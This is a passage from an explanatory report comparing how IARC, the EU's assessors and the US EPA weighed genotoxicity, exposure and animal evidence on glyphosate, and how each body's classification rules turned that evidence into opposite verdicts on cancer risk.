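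"Genotoxicity" covers both a break that the cell repairs within hours and a permanent mutation. IARC's panel had good grounds for concluding that glyphosate can break DNA in a dish. The regulators gave more weight to whether it causes lasting genetic damage in a living mammal, for which there is much less evidence.

### Mice injected with near-lethal doses

IARC's panel listed 11 results for pure glyphosate in living mammals, five of them positive. Four of the positive results came from one paper and the fifth from another. For both papers, researchers injected glyphosate into the abdomens of mice, at total doses of 300 or 400 mg/kg.

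The EU assessors had a larger set of 16 studies on body cells and two on sperm or egg cells, some with oral doses of up to 5,000 mg/kg. According to Tarazona and colleagues, only two were positive, probably the same two papers. Both injected mice with doses in the range that kills half of them, and the assessors found major flaws in one. Dying cells cut up their own DNA, so breaks can appear at such doses even if the chemical does not attack DNA. Tarazona and colleagues criticise IARC's panel for not discussing this possibility. They cite two sources for it, a paper by Heydens of Monsanto and his colleagues and a JMPR report.

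They also point out that IARC left out four negative studies that JMPR had described. The publication rule does not explain this omission, because the panel had used JMPR's summaries for the rodent tumours. Adding them would change the tally from 5 positives in 11 studies to 5 in 15. They also complain that most of the positive results came from the liver, which JMPR considers unsuitable for such tests after an injection into the abdomen. This is less convincing, because IARC's table lists only two of the five in the liver. One was in the kidney and two were in bone marrow, the usual tissue for a micronucleus test.

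Rodents absorb no more than about 40% of the glyphosate they swallow, so an injection puts more into the body than the same dose by mouth. This makes oral studies more realistic but less sensitive, and a negative result in bone marrow is reassuring only if enough glyphosate reached the marrow. IARC's panel found that Kier and Kirkland's supplement lacked proof of this, among other details. But the injected doses were far higher than those farmers encounter. In a study of 48 American farmers that IARC cites, the highest estimated dose absorbed on a day of spraying was 0.004 mg/kg. The lower dose in the positive mouse studies was about 75,000 times as high.

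### Benbrook's count

In *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (2019), Charles Benbrook, an American pesticide consultant, tried to explain the disagreement by counting tests. He compiled the genotoxicity assays cited in EPA's 2016 paper and IARC's monograph, then sorted them by type, by what they tested, and by whether a company had submitted them to regulators or a journal had published them. He counted an assay as positive if its authors reported a statistically significant genotoxic response at any dose and IARC or EPA agreed. He counted it as negative only if it was negative at every dose.

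Of 95 company assays, one was positive, compared with 89 of 122 published assays. The table gives his figures for pure glyphosate.

| Type of test | Company assays: positive / total | Published assays: positive / total |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation in bacteria | 0 / 23 | 0 / 4 |
| Gene mutation in mammals or their cells | 0 / 4 | 1 / 2 |
| Visible chromosome damage in cells | 0 / 4 | 3 / 5 |
| Micronuclei in cells | None | 4 / 6 |
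| Visible chromosome damage in animals | 0 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Micronuclei in animals | 1 / 14 | 2 / 6 |
| DNA damage, mostly comet and strand-swapping tests | 0 / 2 | 23 / 27 |
| **All** | **1 / 52 (2%)** | **35 / 52 (67%)** |

Company laboratories concentrated on bacterial tests, which almost never give a positive result for glyphosate, while academic laboratories concentrated on tests for DNA breaks, which usually do. If the companies' 52 tests had been positive as often as published tests of the same types, about 16 of them, or 30%, would have been positive. The choice of tests therefore accounts for more than half of the gap between the 67% positive rate in published tests and the 2% rate in company tests. This estimate is rough, since 5 of the 16 expected positives come from a type of test with only two published results, both positive.

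The rest of the gap has several possible causes. Benbrook reports that company studies sometimes found a response but classified it as negative because the dose was excessive or had otherwise killed cells. Academics may be less likely to publish negative results, although 27% of the published assays were negative. Guideline studies follow set protocols, which makes them easier to compare but not necessarily more sensitive. The commentary *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides* criticizes regulators for giving little weight to otherwise sound studies that do not follow good laboratory practice.

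Counting assays also gives a poor test the same weight as a good one, and a paper that reports four results counts four times. Benbrook's rule for a positive result is generous. A harmless chemical put through five independent comparisons at the 0.05 level has a 23% chance of at least one positive. False positives at that rate could not produce 23 positives in 27, but they could account for some of the scattered results. Repetition also inflates the negative count. Benbrook notes that EPA requires only one bacterial test of an active ingredient, yet companies submitted 51 on glyphosate and its products. Some of the tests were repeated because several manufacturers each needed their own data.

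He found that EPA cited only 51 of the 118 assays in IARC's main tables. This is less serious than it sounds, because most of the missing ones tested fish, reptiles, insects, plants or other non-mammals. EPA cited 40 of the 54 assays on mammals (including people) or their cells. His figures are also not fully consistent, because elsewhere in the paper he reports seven positives among 109 company assays that IARC had not considered.

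Benbrook has been an expert witness for plaintiffs in the glyphosate litigation since 2016, and says their lawyers had no part in the paper. His counts are still useful because he published the underlying lists. His survey of later research is less persuasive. He found 27 studies published from February 2015 to December 2018 and called 26 positive, but one of those 26 concerned the coating of nerve fibres, which is not a measure of DNA damage.

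### Glyphosate or the surfactant

Benbrook gives EPA's focus on pure glyphosate as a second reason for the disagreement. EPA listed tests of formulations only in an appendix. It gave most weight to studies in living animals and, by his account, found no convincing evidence that glyphosate causes mutations in them when they swallow it. (His third reason, that EPA considered mainly exposure through food, belongs with the exposure evidence.)

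Formulations can be more potent than pure glyphosate. In one study that Benbrook cites, a Roundup product damaged DNA in human white blood cells at one fiftieth of the concentration needed with pure glyphosate. In another, which IARC reviewed, a formulation left chemical attachments on DNA in mouse liver and kidney, while glyphosate alone, tested at a lower dose, did not. The EU assessors also took this seriously. Tarazona and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out genotoxicity for one added ingredient and some formulations.

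But by Benbrook's own count, 67% of published assays of pure glyphosate were positive, compared with 75% for formulations. Results depended far more on a study's source than on whether it tested pure glyphosate or a formulation. The workshop report *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely* likewise did not treat formulations as a main reason for the opposite verdicts.

Formulations also give inconsistent results in animals. IARC lists one experiment in which injecting mice with 25 mg/kg of a product increased micronuclei, and two in which injecting 200 mg/kg of other products did not. A single oral dose of 1,080 mg/kg also had no effect. Differences between products or strains of mice might explain the inconsistency, but nobody can infer a dose-response relationship from these experiments.

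### Oxidative stress

IARC's second "strong" rating, for evidence of oxidative stress, caused less argument. Researchers had found signs of it in the blood, liver, kidneys and brains of rodents given glyphosate, and in several kinds of human cell. Some also tested whether reactive oxygen compounds caused the effects they saw. If blocking a suspected cause makes the effect disappear, that is better evidence than finding the two together. In one experiment on human skin cells, a glyphosate formulation raised oxidant levels by about 90%, and an antioxidant given beforehand prevented the rise.

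The evidence for pure glyphosate is less consistent. A formulation caused oxidative stress in a human liver cell line, but glyphosate alone did not. In white blood cells, glyphosate increased oxidative DNA damage at 580 µg/mL but not at lower concentrations. Red blood cells responded at about 42 µg/mL. IARC's panel also warned that a dye used in several studies is an unreliable marker when used alone.

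According to Portier, EFSA agreed that glyphosate causes oxidative stress but considered this irrelevant to cancer without other signs that glyphosate was carcinogenic. Infections and hard exercise also cause oxidative stress, so it is a weak predictor of cancer. But it could plausibly explain the DNA breaks in the comet assays, since glyphosate does not readily bind to DNA itself. EFSA's reasoning holds only if it judged the tumours and the DNA damage correctly.

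### People in sprayed communities

Studies of exposed people avoid the problem of unrealistic doses. IARC's panel had no such studies of oxidative stress, but it had three of genetic damage. These covered people in Colombia and Ecuador who lived near areas where aircraft sprayed glyphosate formulations, mainly to destroy drug crops.

In the Colombian study, published in 2009, Bolognesi and colleagues recruited 137 women of reproductive age and their partners in five regions. In three regions with aerial spraying, they took blood before the spraying, five days after and four months after, and counted micronuclei in white blood cells. The counts rose in all three. IARC gives p-values for the increases but not their size.

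| Region | People | Purpose of spraying | p-value, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nariño | 55 | Destroying coca and poppies | Below 0.001 |
| Putumayo | 53 | Destroying coca and poppies | 0.01 |
| Valle del Cauca | 27 | Ripening sugar cane | Below 0.001 |

Comparing the same people before and after the spraying removes differences in age, smoking history and genes. IARC's panel singled out this study in explaining its verdict. But the increases did not match the amounts sprayed in each region, and the panel reported no overall association between micronuclei and people's own accounts of contact with the spray. Four months later, the counts had fallen significantly in only one region. Even before the spraying, people in these regions had more micronuclei than people in a region that did not use pesticides. So did people in a fourth region, which used pesticides but had no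 aerial spraying. Other pesticides may therefore have contributed. The before-and-after comparison also had no unsprayed group, so it cannot separate the effect of the spraying from that of anything else that changed over those days.

In Ecuador, Paz-y-Miño and colleagues found more DNA breaks in 24 people sampled two weeks to two months after spraying than in 21 unexposed people (p < 0.001). They later examined 92 residents of ten border communities two years after the last spraying and found normal chromosomes. Cells may have repaired the earlier breaks, but the second study used a different test on different people, and many damaged blood cells could have died within two years.

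## Exposure evidence and the claim that the bodies answered different questions

A chemical that damages DNA at high doses may still pose little danger to people who absorb very little of it. The most popular explanation for the opposite verdicts is that IARC assessed hazard while the regulators assessed risk, so both can be right. Reuters reported the week after EFSA announced its conclusion that IARC highlights anything that might cause cancer under some conditions, however rare, while EFSA considers whether normal use poses an unacceptable risk. Peter Jenkinson, a genotoxicologist who managed a chemicals consultancy, told Reuters that the two opinions were "not directly comparable". Colin Berry, a pathologist who had been a consultant for Monsanto, said the risk was low because farm use is strictly controlled and consumers can buy only very weak solutions.

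If the bodies answered different questions, the scientists have little left to argue about. Someone could accept both IARC's claim that glyphosate can cause cancer and EFSA's claim that it is unlikely to do so at the doses people receive. Exposure measurements support EFSA's claim well, at least for people exposed to glyphosate only through food.

### How much glyphosate people take in

The body clears glyphosate quickly, so researchers usually measure recent exposure in urine. The table's figures for the US public come from a government health survey, as reported in *Glyphosate Induces Liver Macrophage Pyroptosis via Mitochondrial Damage-Mediated cGAS-STING Activation*. The European figures come from a review, *Human Biomonitoring of Glyphosate Exposures*. The campaign group Friends of the Earth Europe sponsored the 18-country survey, which was not peer-reviewed. The figures for people who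 spray glyphosate come from *Historical evidence of glyphosate exposure from a US agricultural cohort* (2019) and a second review, *The evidence of human exposure to glyphosate*.

| Group | People or samples | Share with measurable glyphosate | Concentration in urine (µg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2013–2018 | 3,654 | 76% | Mean 0.49 |
| Public in 18 European countries | 182 | 44% | Mean 0.21, highest 1.82 |
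| German public, 2001–2015 | 399 | 32% | Highest 2.8 |
| Wisconsin farmers after spraying | 18 | 39% | Mean 4.04 where measurable, highest 12.0 |
| Horticultural workers | 20 | – | Mean 1.08 before spraying, 2.53 at peak |
| Sri Lankan rice farmers | 10 | – | Median 73.5, highest 80.0 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because laboratories have different detection limits. The Wisconsin mean also leaves out 11 farmers with no measurable glyphosate, and counting them as zero would lower it to about 1.6. The Sri Lankan farmers lived in a region with widespread kidney disease, and some of their glyphosate may have come from well water. Apart from them, people who had just sprayed had several times as much glyphosate in their urine as the general public. Children's exposure looks similar to adults'. *Update on human exposure to glyphosate* added five studies, whose participants included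 389 children, and none of the five had an average above the Wisconsin farmers'.

The EU based its safety limits for glyphosate on studies of pregnant rabbits, which were more sensitive to it than rats or mice. According to Tarazona and colleagues, neither the rabbits nor their young showed harm at 50 mg/kg a day. Assessors divided that dose by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake (ADI) of 0.5 mg/kg, or 35 mg for a 70 kg adult. For people who work with glyphosate, they limited the amount absorbed to 0.1 mg/kg a day, a fifth of the ADI, because the gut absorbs only about a fifth of the glyphosate a person swallows.

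To estimate how much glyphosate Europeans eat, Tarazona and colleagues used more than 10,000 food samples that national authorities had tested between 2012 and 2014. Only 6.3% contained measurable glyphosate, and 0.2% exceeded the legal limit. The researchers treated every sample below the measurable level as if it were at that level, which overstates intake. Even so, estimated long-term intake was at most 0.6% of the ADI, or 0.003 mg/kg a day. The highest short-term estimate, for someone eating the most contaminated lentils, was 23% of the limit for a single day.

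### A margin of exposure

Toxicologists compare doses like these with the animal experiments by calculating a margin of exposure, which is a dose that caused no effect in animals divided by the dose that people receive. In the 1993 mouse study, four males had haemangiosarcomas at 1,000 mg/kg a day and none did at 300 mg/kg, so 300 can serve as the animal dose. The human dose can be worked out from the US average in urine, assuming a 70 kg adult who passes two litres a day, absorbs 20% of the glyphosate swallowed and excretes all of that in urine:

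- glyphosate in urine = 0.49 µg/L × 2 L = 0.98 µg a day
- glyphosate swallowed = 0.98 ÷ 0.20 = 4.9 µg a day
- dose = 4.9 ÷ 70 = 0.07 µg/kg, or 0.00007 mg/kg a day
- margin of exposure = 300 ÷ 0.00007 = about 4.3 million

The margin depends on how much glyphosate the body absorbs. If people absorbed only 1% of what they swallowed, the same urine levels would mean they had swallowed 20 times as much, and the margin would fall to about 210,000. Using the European dietary estimate of 0.003 mg/kg instead of the intake estimated from urine gives a margin of 100,000. EU law requires a safety margin of at least 100 when assessors set limits such as the ADI, and all of these margins are far above that minimum.

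Farmers have a smaller margin. Among the 48 American farmers in the study IARC cites, the highest estimated absorption on a day of spraying was 0.004 mg/kg. A mouse eating 300 mg/kg would absorb about 60 mg/kg, 15,000 times as much. But some cases are less reassuring than the averages. EFSA's review found that people applying glyphosate need protective equipment, and Tarazona and colleagues cite estimates for children entering recently sprayed areas that exceed the new EU limit.

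The margins also depend on which animal experiments are correct. The lowest dose in the Ramazzini Institute's study was 0.5 mg/kg a day, about 170 times the European dietary estimate. If glyphosate caused tumours at that dose, the margin for consumers would be smaller still, and the ADI would not protect them.

A margin of exposure assumes that a low enough dose is harmless, but this may not be true of a chemical that causes cancer by damaging DNA. Regulators therefore have to decide how a chemical might cause cancer before they choose a method for estimating the risk. Tarazona and colleagues considered a safe threshold valid for glyphosate because they did not think it was a potent DNA-damaging carcinogen. Someone who accepted IARC's rating of the evidence for genotoxicity as "strong" might want more evidence before relying on a threshold.

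The following estimates assume that there is no threshold and that risk is proportional to dose. If 1,000 mg/kg a day gave 8% of mice haemangiosarcomas, 0.003 mg/kg a day would give a lifetime risk of 0.08 × 0.003 ÷ 1,000, or about one in four million. A farmer who absorbed 0.004 mg/kg daily for life, equivalent to swallowing 0.02 mg/kg a day, would have a risk of about one in 600,000. The estimates ignore differences between mice and people, but some human studies suggest a far larger lymphoma risk. A relative risk of 1.3 would mean about seven extra cases per 100,000 American men each year, or roughly one man in 360 over 40 years. For glyphosate to cause that many lymphomas, people would have to be far more sensitive to it than mice, or another ingredient in the products would have to contribute. The exposure data are therefore also a reason to doubt that glyphosate explains the whole excess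 among farmers.

### Whether the regulators were judging risk

These calculations show that IARC could be right about the hazard while the risk to consumers is tiny. But when EFSA rejected a cancer classification, it was also making a claim about hazard. It said glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic *hazard*, and its staff understood how hazard differs from risk. Tarazona and colleagues explain that pesticide assessors first identify what harm a substance can do, then estimate exposure for each use. The cancer classification belongs to the first stage. They also write that a hazard is intrinsic to a substance and so should be the same in every evaluation, and their summary table lists EFSA's and IARC's conclusions side by side under "Hazard".

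EFSA's executive director, Bernhard Url, used the same language when he replied to Portier's criticisms. According to FoodIngredientsFirst (2016), he called IARC's work a first screening and EFSA's a "more comprehensive hazard assessment". He was claiming that EFSA had answered IARC's question more thoroughly. IARC didn't rely on the popular explanation either, and on its question-and-answer page it again points to the regulators' reliance on unpublished studies.

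EU law gave EFSA's experts little choice but to judge the hazard. It bans substances in the top two cancer categories unless human exposure is negligible. *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009) counts exposure as negligible only if people use the product in closed systems or in other conditions that exclude human contact, and if residues in food stay within a default limit. Spraying a wheat field cannot meet those conditions. If the EU had adopted IARC's view of the hazard and put glyphosate in category 1B, glyphosate would have lost its approval even with a margin of exposure in the millions. The regulation also bans substances that cause heritable mutations, with no exception for negligible exposure. In 2021 the EU extended these hazard criteria to the other ingredients in pesticide products.

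EPA's rules are more compatible with the popular explanation that the bodies answered different questions. "Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" is also a statement about hazard, but EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines define the hazard question as whether a substance can present a carcinogenic hazard to people "and, if so, under what circumstances", so the agency can limit its conclusion to particular doses or routes of exposure. Benbrook's third reason for the split, that EPA had considered mainly exposure through food, depends on a similar idea. But EPA's staff also reviewed the studies of farmers, and they discounted many of the rodent tumours as chance findings, which would not be evidence of a hazard at any dose.

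The human evidence fits the popular explanation even less well. IARC based its "limited" rating on studies of farmers and other workers who had used glyphosate products in the ordinary way. If those studies had found a real effect, it would be a risk at exposures that actually occur, and regulators could not dismiss it by saying that they assess normal use.

In *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, Chartres, Sass and colleagues (2022) also ruled out the different mandates as a main reason for the agencies' disagreement, though Portier was a co-author.

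### The part of the split that it does explain

The popular explanation does help with very high doses. Tarazona and colleagues say that regulators exclude tumours caused by excessive toxicity because they want to know whether a chemical can cause cancer at lower doses. IARC's rules contain no such exclusion, so IARC and the EU assessors meant slightly different things by "hazard". IARC's panel could count kidney tumours in mice eating more than 4,000 mg/kg a day as evidence that glyphosate can cause cancer, while the EU assessors could regard the same tumours as irrelevant to the hazard they were classifying.

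But IARC's panel didn't accept that toxicity explained the tumours. The agency says that cancers appeared without toxicity and that rare tumours may be visible only at high doses. The disagreement also doesn't apply to the 1993 haemangiosarcomas or the 2009 lymphomas, since neither study exceeded the suggested limit dose. The bodies' different treatment of extreme doses can therefore explain some of the dispute over kidney tumours, but little else in the split between IARC and the two regulators.

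The explanation fits JMPR, the United Nations panel on pesticides in food, much better. In May 2016 it judged that the glyphosate people eat in their food probably poses no "carcinogenic risk" to them. The Western Producer's *Glyphosate unlikely cancer causing, says UN expert* quotes the panel as basing this partly on the absence of carcinogenic potential in rodents at doses relevant to people, which was compatible with its doubts about mice at very high doses. The panel's conclusion is also compatible with IARC's, because a chemical could cause cancer in heavily exposed farmers and still be safe at the levels found in bread. The WHO, which is responsible for IARC and jointly runs JMPR, published answers to questions about the two conclusions alongside the new report, according to EcoWatch's *UN Says Glyphosate ‘Unlikely’ to Cause Cancer* (2016).

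JMPR's conclusion made EFSA's easier to misread. A background paper by BfR (2016) accurately contrasted JMPR's risk assessment with IARC's hazard identification, but its title said that JMPR had confirmed BfR and EFSA's conclusion that "a carcinogenic risk is not to be expected". EFSA had made the broader claim that glyphosate was unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard. Readers who took the three conclusions as equivalent would naturally assume that IARC differed from EFSA for the same reason it differed from JMPR.

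EFSA's public material encouraged the same confusion. Its lay summary, EFSA (2015), has the heading "EFSA explains risk assessment" and presents the cancer verdict together with the new exposure limits. EFSA did assess risk, and a reader could easily miss that it had settled the cancer question at an earlier stage. The claim that the bodies answered different questions is also convenient. Journalists can use it to report a contradiction without judging tumour statistics, and officials can use it to defend one agency without accusing another of a mistake.

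Some of the experts quoted in support of the claim that the bodies answered different questions were making a different point. David Coggon, a professor of occupational medicine, told Reuters that the two agencies worked within different frameworks, but he added that how cautious to be when evidence is uncertain "depends on value judgments". Two panels can differ in how cautious they are even when both are judging hazard. David Eastmond, who served on the 2016 JMPR panel, made a similar point in *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut*, a FactCheck.org article from April 2026. He called the human, animal and mechanistic studies all "messy" and said that people interpret such evidence differently.

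## How each body combined the streams into a verdict

After rating the human, animal and mechanistic evidence, each body has to combine the ratings into one verdict. IARC uses something close to a lookup table. The EU applies legal criteria together with a long list of considerations, and EPA relies on written judgement guided by examples. If these procedures differ enough, identical ratings could lead to opposite verdicts. One way to test this is to apply each body's rules to the other bodies' ratings.

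### IARC's default groups

IARC's *Preamble* (2015), which the agency had last amended in January 2006, contains the rules for the glyphosate meeting. The panel rates the human studies and the animal studies separately, on scales whose four levels have the same names. The two ratings together determine a default group.

| Human evidence | Animal evidence sufficient | Animal evidence limited or inadequate | Animal evidence suggests no effect |
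|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Group 1 | Group 1 | Group 1 |
| Limited | **Group 2A** (glyphosate) | Group 2B | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Group 2B | Group 3 | Group 3 |
| Suggests no effect | Group 3 | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Two studies can meet the definition of "sufficient" animal evidence even if they show different tumours, so the panel could combine the kidney tumours in the 1983 mouse study with the haemangiosarcomas in the 1993 one. It could also have rated the evidence "limited", which covers cases with unresolved questions about how to interpret the studies. That rating would have put glyphosate in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic".

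IARC considers mechanistic evidence last, and it can move an agent out of its default group. Strong mechanistic evidence from exposed people can raise an agent to Group 1 when the animal evidence is sufficient. An agent in Group 2B can move up to 2A if there is strong evidence that the mechanism causing the cancers also operates in humans, or down to 3 if there is strong evidence that it does not. IARC has mostly used such evidence to raise classifications. Tarazona and colleagues cite a count of 52 agents raised and 8 lowered, and note that regulators mostly use evidence about mechanisms other than DNA damage to lower classifications.

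Glyphosate reached Group 2A by default, so the panel did not need its two "strong" mechanistic ratings. Those ratings would have mattered if the unpublished data from the Agricultural Health Study had led the panel to rate the human evidence "inadequate". To keep glyphosate in 2A, the panel would then have needed strong evidence that the rodent tumours arose through a mechanism shared with humans. That is harder to establish than glyphosate's ability to break DNA.

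A panel may place an agent higher or lower than a strict reading of the table's criteria would, and IARC describes the final choice as a matter of scientific judgement. But the glyphosate panel did not need to depart from the criteria, because its verdict follows directly from its ratings.

### The EU criteria

The EU's criteria come from a United Nations system for classifying chemicals, which borrowed IARC's definitions of "sufficient" and "limited" evidence. EFSA's *Specific responses to the open letter sent by Prof. Christopher Portier* quotes official guidance that there is "a strong link" between the two schemes. Sufficient human evidence puts a chemical in category 1A, and sufficient animal evidence puts it in 1B. Limited evidence of either kind usually leads to category 2, although assessors may choose 1B when both kinds are limited. A chemical with weaker evidence is not classified.

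The EU procedure differs from IARC's mainly at an earlier stage, when assessors decide how strong the animal evidence is. Tarazona and colleagues list 11 considerations, including how common the tumour is in untreated animals, whether tumours appear in several organs or species, whether benign growths progress to cancer, and whether the dose was so toxic that it could have caused the tumours indirectly. IARC's Preamble covers many of the same points, but it gives no specific instructions for tumours that appear in only one sex. The mouse tumours that IARC relied on increased only in males. The EU assessors treated this as evidence against a real effect because nobody had proposed a mechanism that would affect only males.

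IARC and the EU also treated results that were not repeated differently. Under IARC's definition, a kidney result in one mouse study and a haemangiosarcoma result in another can count as two positive studies, whereas under the EU approach each was a result that was not repeated in comparable studies.

Several of the 11 considerations depend on one another. The EU assessors had judged that no valid study was positive, so they recorded no significant tumours at multiple sites or in either species, and no need to examine how glyphosate might cause tumours. An assessor who accepted the kidney tumours and haemangiosarcomas would have recorded tumours at two sites, which counts in favour of a real effect. The EU assessors' answers to much of the list therefore followed from their earlier decision to discount trends that lacked a significant pairwise result.

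According to EFSA, the guidance allows either category 2 or no classification when tumours appear only at excessively toxic doses. Even if toxicity did explain the kidney tumours, the assessors still had to choose between those two outcomes, and most chose no classification.

### EPA's five descriptors

EPA's reviewers summarise the evidence in a narrative of one or two pages that opens with one of five descriptors. In its 2005 guidelines, EPA calls the choice of descriptor "a matter of judgment" that "cannot be reduced to a formula". It gives examples for each descriptor but warns that they are neither a checklist nor a limit on when the descriptor applies. The glyphosate evidence resembles examples for four of the five descriptors.

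| Descriptor | One of EPA's examples | Similar glyphosate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to be carcinogenic | Positive animal tests in more than one species, sex, strain, site or route of exposure | Kidney tumours and haemangiosarcomas in male mice, if both effects are real |
| Suggestive evidence | A significant increase at one dose, with no trend | Benign pancreatic tumours in the 1981 rat study |
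| Inadequate information | Positive studies contradicted by equally good studies in the same sex and strain | Haemangiosarcomas in the 1993 mouse study but not the 1983 one |
| Not likely to be carcinogenic | No effect in either sex in good studies of at least two species | All the rat and mouse studies, if glyphosate caused none of the tumours |

Reviewers can therefore follow the same guidelines and choose different descriptors, depending on which results they consider real. In borderline cases, under the guidelines, they should explain why they rejected the other descriptors.

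To choose "not likely", EPA needed data robust enough to show "no basis for human hazard concern". The animal example in the table also applies only when no other animal or human data suggest that the chemical could cause cancer. EPA's staff had concluded that they could not tell whether glyphosate was associated with NHL. They could argue that conflicting studies do not amount to a suggestion of cancer, particularly when the largest study found no association. But some of the case-control studies did find one, and because the staff could not explain it away, the case for "not likely" was weaker than if there had been no sign of an association.

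Unlike IARC's groups, EPA's guidelines also allow a chemical to be called "likely" to cause cancer above a certain dose and "not likely" below it, if the evidence shows that a necessary step towards cancer does not occur at the lower dose. EPA could have used this option for the kidney tumours in mice that ate more than 4,000 mg/kg a day, but only if it accepted that glyphosate caused those tumours and explained how.

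EPA could not dismiss the kidney tumours just because the dose was high. The mice ate feed containing 3% or 4% glyphosate, below the 5% that EPA gives as an example of a practical upper limit for feeding studies. Its example limit of 1,000 mg/kg is for studies that deliver the chemical by stomach tube. Reviewers can still discount a high dose in a feeding study if the animals show signs of excessive toxicity, such as a reduction in weight gain of more than 10%.

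### Putting the ratings through each rule

The three bodies used different terms to rate the evidence, so this section compares their ratings in IARC's terms. EFSA called the human evidence "very limited", but most of its experts considered it too weak to count as "limited" under the EU criteria, so the closest IARC rating is "inadequate". EFSA found no evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in rats or mice, which corresponds roughly to IARC's "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity". EPA's ratings translate in much the same way, because its staff considered the association with cancer in humans undetermined and did not attribute the rodent tumours to glyphosate.

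| Ratings used | IARC's rule | EU criteria | EPA's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC: human limited, animal sufficient, mechanistic strong | **Group 2A** (actual) | Category 1B | Likely to be carcinogenic |
| EFSA: human inadequate, no effect in animals, genotoxicity unlikely | Group 3 or 4 | **No classification** (actual) | Not likely, or inadequate information |
| EPA: human association undetermined, no effect in animals | Group 3 or 4 | No classification | **Not likely** (actual) |

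With IARC's ratings of the evidence, all three bodies' rules put glyphosate in the second-highest category, though the wording differs. With EFSA's or EPA's ratings, none of the rules classifies it as even a possible or suspected carcinogen. The disagreement therefore arose when the bodies rated the evidence, before they combined it.

Group 4 would be hard to justify from the regulators' ratings. When human evidence is inadequate, IARC allows Group 4 only if a broad range of mechanistic data consistently and strongly supports the negative animal results. Tarazona and colleagues counted 58 pesticides that IARC had assessed and found none in Group 4.

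"Very limited" evidence could still count as limited evidence. One EU member state took roughly this view and considered the human studies strong enough for category 2. On that reading, EFSA's ratings would put glyphosate in Group 2B under IARC's rule. That is closer to IARC's Group 2A, but glyphosate would not reach 2A without the animal evidence unless IARC invoked an exception.

To see which rating matters most, the next table starts with IARC's ratings and replaces them one at a time with EFSA's.

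| Rating replaced | IARC's rule | EU criteria | EPA's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Group 2A | Category 1B | Likely |
| Human | Group 2B, or 2A with enough mechanistic support | Category 1B | Likely |
| Animal | Group 2B | Category 2 | Suggestive or likely |
| Mechanistic | Group 2A | Category 1B | Likely |

Under the EU criteria, only replacing the animal rating changes the result. It would take glyphosate out of the category that normally bars a pesticide from the European market. EPA's guidelines also give most weight to the animal rating, although they allow "likely" without animal tumours if other experiments support a plausible human association. Under IARC's default rule, Group 2A depends on both the human and the animal rating.

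The animal studies counted both in their own right and in the rating of the human evidence. EFSA's experts considered whether a causal explanation of the farmers' lymphomas was credible. EFSA says they differed from IARC on this because they had reached different conclusions about the animal and genotoxicity evidence. If they had accepted the rodent tumours, they might also have raised the human evidence to "limited". Under IARC's rule, glyphosate would then have been in Group 2A.

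Tarazona and colleagues think IARC did the same in the opposite direction, finding a weak human association plausible mainly because the panel had already accepted the animal and mechanistic evidence. They were not at the meeting and inferred this from the published documents. Using other evidence to judge plausibility is standard in causal reasoning, but EPA warns that a lack of such support is not a reason to reject causality. The warning matters here because both bodies interpreted the human studies in much the same way until they considered the animal evidence.

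The rules still had some influence on the split, because they affected how each body rated the animal evidence. The EU's rules gave its assessors grounds to discount tumours that appeared at toxic doses or in only one sex, while under IARC's rules two studies that found different tumours supported each other. But under the same rules, IARC's panel could have rated the animal evidence "limited", and EFSA's experts could have chosen category 2.

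### The open letter and EFSA's reply

On 27 November 2015, Portier and 95 other scientists sent an open letter to the EU's health commissioner, Vytenis Andriukaitis, asking for the EU's assessment to be disregarded or corrected. EFSA answered point by point. In 2016 Portier and more than 90 colleagues responded in a journal commentary. Nine of them had served on IARC's panel. Portier and two others disclosed that they were advising a US law firm involved in glyphosate litigation.

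Both sides claimed to have applied the shared definition of "limited" human evidence correctly. Portier's group pointed out that Germany's BfR had rejected the association because it lacked "unequivocal evidence" of a clear and strong link. That standard is closer to "sufficient" than to "limited", which requires only that a causal explanation be credible. The objection is strong because the EU had adopted IARC's definition. EFSA answered that credibility depends partly on the animal and genetic evidence, which is a better reason for its rating than the one BfR's wording gave.

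EFSA was also concerned that the lymphoma studies might not be able to isolate the effect of one pesticide. It noted that Schinasi and Leon's meta-analysis covered 14 groups of pesticides and found significant associations with NHL in nine of them, either for the whole group or for individual chemicals within it. Chance or confounding could explain some of these associations, but the same pattern would appear if several pesticides caused lymphoma, so the count is a reason for caution but isn't evidence that glyphosate is harmless.

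EFSA had the stronger argument about study size. Portier's group contrasted the 92 NHL cases in the first Agricultural Health Study report with the 650 in the pooled American case-control study. EFSA replied that the number of glyphosate users among the cases also matters. There were 71 in the cohort and 36 in the case-control study. Schinasi and Leon had accordingly given the cohort more weight (21%) than the case-control study (15%). The cohort still had a separate weakness, its short follow-up.

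EFSA defended its use of pairwise tests on the rodent studies by arguing that researchers should choose their statistical methods before an experiment starts. The laboratories had designed the studies for pairwise comparisons, and IARC had applied trend tests later. Choosing a test in advance does prevent researchers from searching for one that gives the answer they want. But Portier's group replied that the international and European guidance cited in Germany's report recommended trend tests. Assessors who follow a standing recommendation are not choosing a test to suit the result, even if the original laboratory used a different one.

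EFSA objected that the letter had focused on historical controls and ignored EFSA's other reasons for discounting the tumours. One was that the affected organs showed no pre-cancerous changes. Such changes would have strengthened the case that glyphosate was causing the cancers. Portier's group argued that their absence did not justify discarding a significant increase in tumours. EFSA's better argument was that results were inconsistent between studies, which is true of the haemangiosarcomas whichever statistical test an assessor prefers.

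The two sides also disagreed about whether IARC could have used more of the rodent data. EFSA said that Germany's draft had been public since April 2014 and that IARC had not considered the draft's detailed descriptions of the newer studies. Tarazona and colleagues later wrote, more sympathetically, that IARC could not use some of the studies because only a draft was available when its panel met. Portier's group argued that the additional mouse studies strengthened IARC's case, because EU documents reported significant trends in them for kidney tumours, haemangiosarcomas or lymphomas.

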